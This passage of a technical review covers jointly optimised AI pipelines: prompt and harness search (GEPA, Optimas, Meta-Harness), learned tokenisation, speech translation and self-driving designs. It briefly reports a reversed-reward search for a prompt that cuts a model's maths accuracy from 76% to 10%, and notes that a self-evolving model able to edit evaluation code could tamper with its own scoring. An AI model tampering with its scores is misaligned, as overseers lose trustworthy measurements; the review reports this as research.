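6. The optimiser runs the new version on the same three questions. If the average score rises, the version joins the pool and gets a score on the whole validation set.

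Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out, and the version with the highest average validation score is kept. In one system, the prompt for a second search began as a single line asking for a query. The final prompt told the model to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

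Step 2 chooses a version by Pareto selection, which keeps versions that are best at something even if their average is poor. Suppose version A answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B answers only question 4, and C answers questions 1 and 2. Always revising the best version would mean revising only A. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every question, but keeps B, which may contain a rule that A lacks. It then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, in proportion to the number of questions each leads on. With Pareto selection, GEPA raised the average score across four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the best version.

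### Prompts against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task, each a single pass through the whole system, including scoring.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (obeying exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
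| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scores about six points higher than GRPO on average and uses between a third and a thirteenth as many runs. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs counts only the runs before GEPA found its final prompt (678 on IFBench). GRPO clearly beat GEPA only on AIME-2025, a test with 30 questions, each tried five times, so its lead there amounts to fewer than two questions.

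On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA received written feedback naming the documents that each search still had to find, while GRPO received only a numerical score. Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from those two tasks, and on the other four its lead averages about 0.7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detailed feedback makes learning more efficient, but weaker evidence that changing prompts is better than changing weights. GRPO also trained only a small set of added weights in these tests, though the gap was similar when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer.

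With GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, the untuned systems averaged 53.0. MIPROv2 raised this to 58.7, TextGrad to 59.1 and GEPA to 65.2. TextGrad received the same scores and written feedback as GEPA, except for the feedback addressed to individual stages.

The same search can make a system worse if someone reverses the reward. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that kept the task intact but lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the normal instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

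### Which stage caused the failure?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each stage contributed to a result. A wrong answer may come from a bad query, a poor summary or a mistake in the last call, and the final score is the same in each case.

The simplest solution is to give every stage equal credit. When the only reward comes at the end of a run, GRPO gives every word the model wrote the same credit, so a good query becomes less likely if the model later misreads the documents. These errors tend to cancel out over many runs, which is partly why reinforcement learning needs so many. PPO can give different words different credit because it uses a second network to estimate how well the run is going at each point.

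GEPA takes the prompts in turn, without first identifying which stage caused the failure. It relies on the language model to judge from the records whether the chosen prompt was at fault. It then tests the new version on three questions, which filters out some bad guesses.

*Optimas* gives each stage a reward of its own and trains that reward to predict the final score. To learn the reward for a query-writing stage, it generates two different queries for the same question and runs the rest of the system several times from each. If one query leads to a correct answer in three runs out of four and the other in one out of four, the first is the better query. A language model with a small added output layer then learns to score the better output r⁺ above the worse one r⁻, by minimising

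−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ is the logistic curve. Engineers can then tune the stage on this local reward without running the whole system each time. They can use reinforcement learning for weights, a search over candidates for prompts, and sampling for settings such as the number of documents. *Optimas* accepts a change only if the final score also rises on a small validation set. Since a change to one stage alters what counts as a good output elsewhere, it then updates the local rewards with a little fresh data.

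*Optimas* improved all five systems it was tested on and beat the best rival method by an average of 11.9% in relative terms. With similar numbers of runs, DSPy lowered the scores of two of the systems and TextGrad lowered those of four. TextGrad's results on HotpotQA depended heavily on the set-up. It cut the score from 33.8 to 24.9 in these tests but raised it from 38.0 to 62.3 in tests by Agrawal and colleagues, who used a different system, model and metric and supplied written feedback from the scorer.

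*Optimas* also gives a reason to doubt that a language model can assign credit to stages by reading their outputs. Given 20 examples and asked which of two outputs from a stage would lead to the better final result, GPT-4o was right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. The learned rewards were right 78.0% of the time. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it had to predict the consequences of an output, whereas the model in GEPA is shown what happened.

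Tuning one stage at a time can miss an improvement that requires two stages to change together. The convergence proof for *Optimas* establishes convergence only to a point where no change to a single stage would help. Local rewards also reproduce the biases of the final metric. In one system that used F1, which penalises surplus words, the local reward came to favour short outputs, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length.

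### Optimising the code around the model

Besides the prompt, a model depends on code, often called a harness or scaffold, that decides what to store, what to retrieve and what to show the model at each step. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) automated the design of this code while leaving the model unchanged. A coding agent, which is a language model that can use developer tools, writes new harnesses. The system tests each one and saves its code, scores and full logs in a folder, all of which the agent can search before its next attempt. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In the most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

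Access to the full logs made a large difference. On a text-classification task, the median harness scored 34.6% when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the logs. The logs can also help the agent work out which change caused a result. In one search, two early candidates made the system worse. Each combined a structural fix with the same kind of prompt change, so the agent identified the prompt change as the likely cause and tested the structural fixes separately. It then tried a safer addition, which became the best candidate of the search.

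On held-out classification questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best harness designed by hand. Most of that gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy on a chemistry task fell from 16% to 14%.

The results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult computer tasks, are less reliable because the search and the final test used the same tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues checked for overfitting by looking for task-specific text in the code, but this cannot rule out general design choices that happen to suit those 89 tasks.

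*AutoDesign* (2026) later applied the approach to long design projects, again with fixed model weights. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) extends it by training one model both to solve tasks and to edit its harness. It reports that a model with eight billion parameters did about as well on the classification task as Meta-Harness, which relies on a much stronger outside agent. The model can also edit code used for evaluation, which could let it tamper with its own scoring.

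### Transfer and cost

Tuned prompts can work on a model other than the one they were tuned for. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2 points gained by tuning for that model directly. The share was almost 90% on HotpotQA but less than 20% on LiveBench-Math. A rule about which documents to look for is useful to any model, but advice on avoiding a small model's mathematical mistakes may not be. The experiment tested transfer only from a weaker model to a stronger one.

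Harnesses show a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues searched for a way to retrieve solved problems that would help models with olympiad mathematics, and chose the method that worked best with one model. On 200 new problems, it improved that model by 3.0 points and four others by about 5.1 on average, compared with no retrieval. But ordinary keyword search provided most of the benefit, and the discovered method beat it by only 1.3 points across the five models. The classification harness also carried over to nine new datasets, averaging 73.1%, against 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for the model without examples.

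The search can be cheap. Optimising prompts for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 using GEPA and $76 using MIPROv2. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates on the validation set, so a smaller set would reduce the cost further. *Optimas* used about 700 runs per system on average. A Meta-Harness search takes a few hours, but one evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of logs, compared with at most 26,000 in the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues surveyed. *HERO* (2026) used Meta-Harness as a baseline for program-writing tasks. It fixed the number of runs in advance, and the searches ended after 4 to 11 rounds.

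For a system with many users, the length of the text sent with every question may matter more than the cost of the search. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain worked examples. The classification harness added about 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for ACE.

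## What happens when hand-built stages are replaced by learned ones?

Engineers can replace a hand-built stage with a network trained jointly with the rest of the pipeline. Researchers have tried this with a language model's tokeniser, the transcript in speech translation and the list of detected objects in a self-driving car. The results depend largely on how much training data exists for each stage and how much information the old stage discarded.

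### Learning where to divide text

The usual tokeniser, byte-pair encoding (BPE), builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of units. Engineers fix this vocabulary before they train the model. A model that receives a whole word as one unit has no direct access to the word's letters. Using raw bytes, the small numbers in which computers store text, would solve this, but an English text would then take up about 4.6 times as many units as it does with one common tokeniser.

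Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built H-Net, a model that learns where to divide the bytes while it learns to predict them:

1. A small encoder network turns each byte into a vector, using the bytes before it as context.
2. A router compares each vector with the one before and calculates the probability of a boundary between them.
3. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network, which holds most of the parameters and so works on a much shorter sequence.
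4. The model copies each output of the main network to every byte up to the next boundary, and a small decoder predicts the next byte.

The boundary probability is

pₜ = ½(1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

where qₜ and kₜ₋₁ are learned transformations of the two neighbouring vectors, and the cosine runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.2, and a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7. The router places a boundary wherever the probability is at least 0.5.

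That threshold is a discrete choice, so it would block the gradient. H-Net gets around it by blending each output ẑₜ of the main network with the blended output before it:

z̄ₜ = Pₜẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ)z̄ₜ₋₁

Pₜ is the probability of the boundary that started the chunk. When Pₜ is 0.7, the bytes in the chunk receive 70% of the new output and 30% of the earlier blend. If more of the new output would have improved the prediction, the gradient raises Pₜ. H-Net also uses the straight-through estimator for the router's confidence. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, the number of boundaries fluctuated widely during training and the predictions got much worse.

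Prediction error alone would not keep the sequence short, because the model pays no penalty for sending every byte to the main network. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a second loss:

ratio loss = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

F is the share of positions with a boundary, G is the average boundary probability, and N is the number of bytes the engineers want in each chunk. When F and G are equal, the loss reaches its minimum of 1 at 1/N, and with N = 6 it rises to 1.8 if there is a boundary at every second byte. H-Net therefore learns where to place boundaries, but engineers still set roughly how often they occur by choosing N.

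Hwang and colleagues gave every model the same text and about the same computation per byte. The two columns show scores at the levels of computation used by tokenised models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model | Where it divides the text | Average of seven tests, smaller scale | Average of seven tests, larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | BPE tokeniser | 53.3% | 55.5% |
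| H-Net with a written rule | At spaces and similar characters | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one learned stage | Learned boundaries | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two learned stages | Learned boundaries, then learned groups of chunks | 55.5% | 58.2% |

The two-stage model beat the tokeniser by 2.2 and 2.7 points. The case for learning the boundaries is weaker in English, where a single learned stage did no better than cutting at spaces, which is mostly what it had learned to do. The main comparison includes no two-stage model with hand-written rules, so the two-stage model's extra gain over the single-stage one could come from the second round of compression as much as from learning.

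Learned boundaries clearly helped in Chinese, which has no spaces to cut at. On a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the tokenised model scored 59.9%, the space-rule model 62.9% and the two-stage model 66.3%. On computer code, the space rule and the learned boundaries predicted text equally well, and both beat the tokeniser. In DNA, which has no obvious units, H-Net needed 3.6 times less data to match models that read one base at a time.

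H-Net was also more accurate on damaged text. On HellaSwag questions with random capitals, dropped letters and similar changes, the two-stage model averaged 40.9% and the tokenised model 32.3%. The version with the space rule scored 39.8%, so most of this benefit did not require learned boundaries.

The Byte Latent Transformer chooses boundaries using a separately trained network's uncertainty about the next byte. Hwang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they considered it too complex to set up and control, so their experiments do not directly compare joint and stage-wise learning of boundaries.

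Work in 2026 has concentrated on the parts of H-Net that were still designed by hand. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) revisits the compression target, and *SOMBRERO* (2026) measures and steers where the boundaries fall. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to place the boundaries. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) compares H-Net with a dozen fixed methods and with a model that sums the probabilities of all possible divisions of a text. H-Net's own comparisons stop at 1.6 billion parameters, so they don't show whether its advantage would hold in a leading model.

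### Transcribe first, or translate the sound?

The traditional way to translate speech is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a text translator translates it. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the translator can't check the recording, so the mistake passes into the translation. This problem is called error propagation. A transcript also loses tone. "She didn't take the money" means something different depending on which word the speaker stresses, but the written sentence is the same.

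The cascade's advantage is that it can use more training data. The recogniser can learn from transcribed recordings and the translator from written translations, and large collections of both exist. A single model that goes directly from speech to translated text needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. Newer systems called SpeechLLMs reduce this problem by connecting a trained audio encoder to a trained language model, so the combined system can use what the language model learned from text.

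Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, compared six SpeechLLMs with twelve cascades and four older direct models, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters, on 16 benchmarks. They concluded that cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best SpeechLLMs could match or beat them in many settings. For clean English speech translated into seven languages, the best cascade scored 93.6 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure, against 94.7 for Voxtral and 94.4 for Qwen3-Omni. The other four SpeechLLMs scored between 71 and 82. On another benchmark, the best cascade led Qwen3-Omni by 88.9 to 87.7. These gaps between the leaders are all smaller than the difference of about two points that people reliably notice.

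OWSM, an open speech model, shows the value of text training most clearly. It scored 51.7 when it translated the English recordings itself, and 91.8 when it only transcribed them and a language model, Aya Expanse, translated the transcripts. OWSM evidently transcribed the recordings well enough but translated them poorly.

Cascades did poorly on Mandarin dialects. The quality of nine cascades was 32% to 49% lower than on standard Mandarin, while the drop was 18% for the speech model Voxtral and 20% for Qwen3-Omni. Whisper, another speech model, lost 5% when it translated directly and about 40% when it passed a transcript to a language model. Error propagation is a likely cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Seamless lost about as much translating directly (31%) as in a cascade. These drops are also relative, which makes systems that score low on standard Mandarin look more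 robust than they are.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of architecture from the quality of the components. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) controls for this by using the same language model in both designs. Ultravox, a SpeechLLM, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, as if it were transcribing internally, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The cascades did better with background noise. The SpeechLLMs' internal signals contained information about tone, but the models failed to use it. The paper attributes this to the training objectives and recommends cascades for tasks that need only a transcript.

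Cascades do less well in languages with little recorded speech. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which tests Nigerian languages, both a fine-tuned direct model and Gemini 3.1 translated speech better than a cascade. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that its own Tibetan system also outperformed a cascade. The cascades did worse even though recordings paired with translations are rarer still in these languages. A cascade's advantage depends on both stages being well trained, and a recogniser trained on little speech makes errors that the translator cannot repair.

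If the output is also speech, the voice matters as well as the words. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) scored Qwen3-Omni at 0.880 for translation quality into English and two cascades at 0.861 and 0.852. For speech translated from English, Qwen3-Omni scored 4.32 on an automatic measure of naturalness, while the cascades scored 2.66 and 2.41. That larger gap may be due more to the cascades' speech synthesisers than to joint training, and a team could replace a synthesiser without changing the other stages.

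### From object lists to learned driving

Classic self-driving software has three main stages. Perception finds the road, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, prediction estimates where they will move, and planning chooses a path. In early systems, programmers decided what information each stage passed to the next, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether it was indicating. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables a good driver needs (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). For example, the angle of a pedestrian's head may show whether she has seen the car, but a record of her position and speed omits it.

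UniAD, a research system from 2023, replaced these records with learned vectors. Its networks for detecting, tracking, mapping and predicting pass the vectors to a planner, and all of them train jointly. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), each network still learns its own task, so people can still inspect the detected objects or the predicted movements. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it tuned perception and prediction to support planning instead of treating them as separate goals.

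The intermediate tasks need expensive labels. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a rival to UniAD that doesn't need hand-drawn 3D labels. UAD's planned paths had a collision rate of 0.43% three seconds ahead, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

Both collision rates come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded drive. The car never follows the plan, so the planner's mistakes cannot build up. Suppose a planner steers five centimetres too far to the left every half-second. An open-loop test starts each new plan from the recorded path, so it measures an error of five centimetres each time. On a real road, the car would be two metres off after 20 seconds. A planner can also score well by assuming the car will continue at its current speed and direction, since that is what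 happens in most recorded drives.

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its own plan and the consequences affect its next decision. UAD beat VAD, a successor to UniAD, by 41 points on the overall driving score in one simulated town. According to a review of 2022–2023 systems, UniAD had been validated only in open-loop tests. Even closed-loop results depend on how realistically the other road users react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens replayed recordings to stepping into a video in which the traffic does not react to the car.

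### What the companies build

Waymo trains the stages of its driving model jointly, with gradients passing through the whole model, but keeps some outputs that people can read. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three networks. One combines data from cameras, lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and radar for fast reactions, and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. The third uses the outputs of both to predict traffic and propose a path. The model produces explicit objects and road features alongside the learned vectors, and a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

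Tesla describes its self-driving software as a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, wrote in a post reported by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that gradients run from the controls to the sensor inputs. One of his examples is a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to specify how bad each option is, whereas a network can learn the preference from human drivers. In the same post, reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". He has acknowledged, however, that Tesla's earlier modular software was easier to debug.

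Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, develops its layers independently. Its *Compound AI* (2025) combines some end-to-end learning with several kinds of sensor, overlapping algorithms and fixed safety rules. NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side, an end-to-end one for the main driving and a classical one that adds safety limits. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also favours a design between the modular and the purely end-to-end.

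The labels exaggerate the differences between these systems. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's article that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which a system with separate modules can also use. Wayve, a British company that promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram. All these descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest, and none reports a test in which only the architecture differs.

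### Does a safety case need readable stages?

Waymo argues that a developer cannot make a safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use) for a black box. If engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether perception found them, and after a failure they can see which stage went wrong. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that such a standard would also favour Waymo over newer rivals. Mobileye says in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* that modular designs tend to fit regulation more naturally.

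A readable stage does not by itself guarantee that errors will be caught. Waymo uses explicit objects to help validate the proposed path, but the same model produces both. If that model misses a pedestrian, a check that relies on its list of objects will miss her too. A second perception system, like the one in NVIDIA's design, guards against this better, as long as the two systems do not fail in the same situations.

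The alternative is to judge the whole car by its record. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company puts the reduction at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three, while human drivers would have had about 50, or one every 4.4 million miles. Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who said that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

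These figures also show how much driving such evidence requires. A fleet with no serious crashes would need to drive about 13 million miles to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none over that distance about 30% of the time. Airbag and injury crashes are more common, and Waymo's lower rates of both in Atlanta were statistically significant.

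Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, so it could collect 13 million in about three weeks. A new company can't do this before launch, and after a major software update, earlier miles are weaker evidence about the current system. Road data can therefore confirm that a large fleet is safe, but the initial decision to deploy the cars has to rest on other evidence. Closed-loop simulation can supply some of that evidence for any architecture, and Tesla has built a learned simulator for this purpose.

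Waymo's record cannot show whether readable stages are necessary, because its cars use both joint training and explicit outputs. Answering that question would require crash rates from a driverless fleet that operates in similar places without such outputs. Teslarati's account of Elluswamy's post reports that Tesla collects the equivalent of 500 years of driving data a day, but it gives no crash rates.

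### Data and the interface

Raw text is almost ideal for joint training because every byte is an example of the final task and needs no labelling. This helps explain why H-Net could learn where to split text. Its gain in English was only a few points, probably in part because a tokeniser already discards little, as software can turn the tokens back into the original text. In speech translation, by contrast, the transcript passed between stages discards tone, and there are few examples of speech paired with translations.

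Recordings of driving are plentiful, but few contain the rare events that determine whether a car is safe. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, and his colleague Shai Shalev-Shwartz have argued that learning from the final result alone can require vastly more examples than learning the stages separately. Waymo's mixed interface is one response. It combines learned vectors, which keep details that a list of objects would lose, with explicit objects, which give engineers something to train and test separately.

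Later stages may not use all the information a richer interface gives them. The SpeechLLMs kept information about tone but did not use it, and a driving network could likewise fail to use the angle of a pedestrian's head if too few of its training examples depended on it.

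## Why can joint training fail even when the metric is right?

A metric can rank finished systems correctly and still provide no usable signal for improving an early stage. Joint training can also fail because it has too few examples, measures the effects of a change too early, overfits to noise in the held-out data, or produces stages that work only with each other.

### Stages that block one another

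Glasmachers tested joint training on a deliberately simple pipeline. Each stage is a tiny network with 94 parameters that has to copy its input, one of ten symbols, through four internal units. A single stage learns this easily. Glasmachers stacked several and trained them together on whether the last output matched the first input.

Each extra module multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five modules, eight out of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations, although the whole stack had fewer than 500 parameters.

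Glasmachers also put copying modules on top of a network that recognises handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. One module reduced the accuracy slightly. With two, only three runs in ten learned to recognise all the digits, and with three, only one in ten did. With four, no part of the network learned anything.

An untrained module disrupts both the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, it produces nearly the same output for every symbol, so later modules receive little information about the input. In the backward pass, the correction for an early module is multiplied by the slopes of all the later ones, which are small and mostly random before training. The internal units follow a logistic curve, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. When all ten outputs are equally likely, the softmax at the end has a slope of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With connection weights of 1, the correction therefore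 shrinks to about 2% of its size along a path through one module, and to less than a millionth through four.

Glasmachers calls the problems "somewhat contrived", and this one has good remedies. A shortcut connection adds a module's input to its output, so the slope through the module is 1 plus whatever the module contributes, and corrections get through almost intact. Language models train through dozens of layers this way. In the copying task, a shortcut would solve the problem without any learning, which shows how artificial the task is. Intermediate losses also help. Training each module to copy its own input splits the task into several easy problems, but intermediate losses require knowing what each module should output.

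Pretraining is the other usual remedy, but its benefit depends on which stage is already trained. Glasmachers repeated the digit experiment with well-tuned filters in the first layer and randomly initialised copying modules on top. With four modules, the network still learned nothing, though training did not damage the filters. Each module could learn once the others were trained and fixed. Engineers who add a new stage near the end of a pipeline may therefore need to train it alone before they connect it.

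In another of Glasmachers' experiments, a robot on a small grid plans five moves in advance. One module learns to predict what each move does, and another uses those predictions to choose moves. Each module learned reliably alone, but together they succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. The first module learned only about moves the robot tried, which were only those that already looked good. Shortcuts would not fix this failure. Training the first module on random moves did, but random exploration is often inefficient. The same failure can arise wherever one stage decides what data another stage receives.

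### When partial progress earns nothing

The task itself can obscure the training signal. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave a system sets of small images, each showing a straight line that sloped upwards or downwards. The system had to decide whether the number of downward lines in a set was odd or even. One stage scored each image and the next combined the scores.

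The system learned the task for one or two images when it was trained on the final answer alone, but it failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When training also rewarded the first stage for identifying each slope, 2,500 steps were enough.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the second stage already works perfectly, and the first stage improves from identifying 55% of slopes correctly to 56%.

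| Images per question | Final accuracy when the first stage is 55% correct | Final accuracy when it is 56% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 56% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 50.72% |
| 3 | 50.05% | 50.09% |
| 4 | 50.005% | 50.010% |

With three or more images, the improvement is too small to stand out from the random variation between batches. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the task, that the information in the gradient about the right first stage falls exponentially as the number of images grows. They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training and found it extremely small with three or more images. They therefore reject an earlier paper's explanation of a similar failure, that training had got stuck in a local minimum.

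Deciding between odd and even is unusually sensitive to errors, because one mistake reverses the answer. A better retriever, by contrast, usually helps a mediocre reader at least a little. Improving the first stage also raises the final score more when that stage is already fairly accurate. If pretraining had brought it to 90%, one more percentage point would raise the accuracy on three images from 75.6% to 77.6%. This helps explain why reinforcement learning on a final score can work for a language model that already solves some of its tasks, even though the same training would fail from random weights.

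The decomposed system also had an advantage in the comparison because it received a label for every image as well as for every answer. Decomposition does not make every task learnable, either. In a related experiment, a network received correct inputs and had to learn which of them to count before deciding whether the count was odd or even. With about 30 inputs, it did no better than chance.

### How many examples does the final answer require?

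Even a learner that always finds the best fit needs enough data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that must imitate an unknown rule. The rule adds symbols to a text one at a time for T steps, and the last symbol is the answer. The number of examples the learner needs does not depend on T if it sees all the intermediate symbols, but if it sees only the answers, the number can grow at almost any rate between not at all and in proportion to T, depending on the family of possible rules. In the worst case, a hundred-step rule needs on the order of a hundred times as many examples as a one-step rule.

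Predicting only the final answer can also be easier to learn than producing the steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that differ in the first symbol they add but always end with the same answer, so predicting the answer takes no examples, even though learning the first step may take many. Joint training has a similar advantage when the final task does not depend on most of the detail in an intermediate output.

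Computation can be an obstacle even when data are plentiful. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that some simple rules, when applied repeatedly, are computationally hard to learn from final answers under standard assumptions, although a single step is easy to learn. All these results describe one rule applied many times, whereas the stages of a pipeline usually differ. The theory can therefore help identify what might go wrong in a real system, but not estimate how much data it needs.

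Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, make a different argument, about very rare failures in self-driving cars. Testing a whole system can distinguish a failure rate of ε from one of 2ε only with about 1/ε examples or more. If the target is one failure in a billion, that means about a billion examples. Suppose instead that an accident requires T separate things to go wrong at once, such as the camera and the radar both missing a car. Then

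P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where each p is the probability of one failure and c limits how much the earlier failures can raise the probability of the next. With three failures, each with a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can check each one-in-a-million rate with millions of examples, without ever seeing an accident.

The argument depends on c, which testers can't measure from those examples. Suppose both sensors tend to miss the same unusual cars, so that the radar misses 1% of the cars the camera misses, instead of one in a million. The probability that both fail is then 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹², and testers would need about a hundred million examples to expect a single case.

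The bound for the whole car also includes the probability of an accident when every stage works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre exploding, and assume that such events are rare enough to ignore. But this term also covers a planner that hits a pedestrian because its list of objects omitted where she was looking, which is the kind of failure joint training is meant to prevent. The proof also applies only to checking a system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think training an end-to-end system probably takes several orders of magnitude more examples than checking it, but they do not prove this.

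### Choices that pay off late

An outer search over training data rarely has enough compute to test every choice with a full training run. If it scores choices after a few steps, it favours whatever helps immediately, which researchers call short-horizon bias.

Suppose a model has a held-out loss of 4 and can train on either simple or difficult text. With simple text, the loss after t steps is 2 + 2 × 0.5ᵗ, which falls quickly and levels off at 2. With difficult text, it is 1 + 3 × 0.9ᵗ, which falls slowly towards 1. After two steps, simple text gives the lower loss, 2.50 against 3.43. Difficult text gives the lower loss from step 11 onwards, and after 20 steps the losses are 1.36 for difficult text and 2.00 for simple text.

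DataRater worked about as well with a two-step window as with longer ones, but Calian and colleagues tried none longer than eight steps. That is less than 0.03% of the 30,000 steps used to train the 400-million-parameter language models in the paper's evaluation. In the example, any window of up to eight steps would lead to simple text being chosen, so similar results across these windows cannot rule out a bias they share.

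Most models trained to the end on DataRater's selected text improved, so the filter was useful despite the bias. Much of the text it removed was garbled, and such text harms a model over any period of training. A short window is more likely to mislead when the choice is between two kinds of good text, which may be why very short windows worsened Driss and colleagues' results. DataRater restarts its language models to cover every stage of training, but it still cannot detect a benefit that takes hundreds of steps to appear.

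When Engstrom and colleagues selected instruction data, they measured the effect of adding a little of each example 150 steps before the end of training. This can miss examples that matter mainly at the beginning. Measuring from an earlier step would capture more of the effect, but gradients tend to explode over long windows unless engineers choose a smoother training recipe.

### Fitting the held-out examples

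In the same experiment, the search adjusted 270,679 counts to fit very few examples of the target tasks.

| Set | Purpose | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Provides the loss for the metagradient | 57 | 23 |
| Validation | Helps choose the settings and when to stop | 228 | 46 |
| Test | Measures the final model | 18,721 | 920 |

As the search went on, loss fell on the validation examples, but it fell faster on the target examples. The widening gap shows overfitting, because the selected data helped with those 23 or 57 target examples more than with others like them. Engstrom and colleagues tried to limit this by using only a random half or quarter of the target set at each step.

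Engineers use the validation set to choose between versions of the pipeline, so the best score on it is partly luck. Suppose 40 data filters all produce models with a true accuracy of 70%, and the validation set has 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 40 will score about 75%. On a third set that the engineers haven't used, the winner should fall back to about 70%, and the drop estimates how much of the winning score was luck. If they then change the filter and test on the third set again, they have started to tune on that set too.

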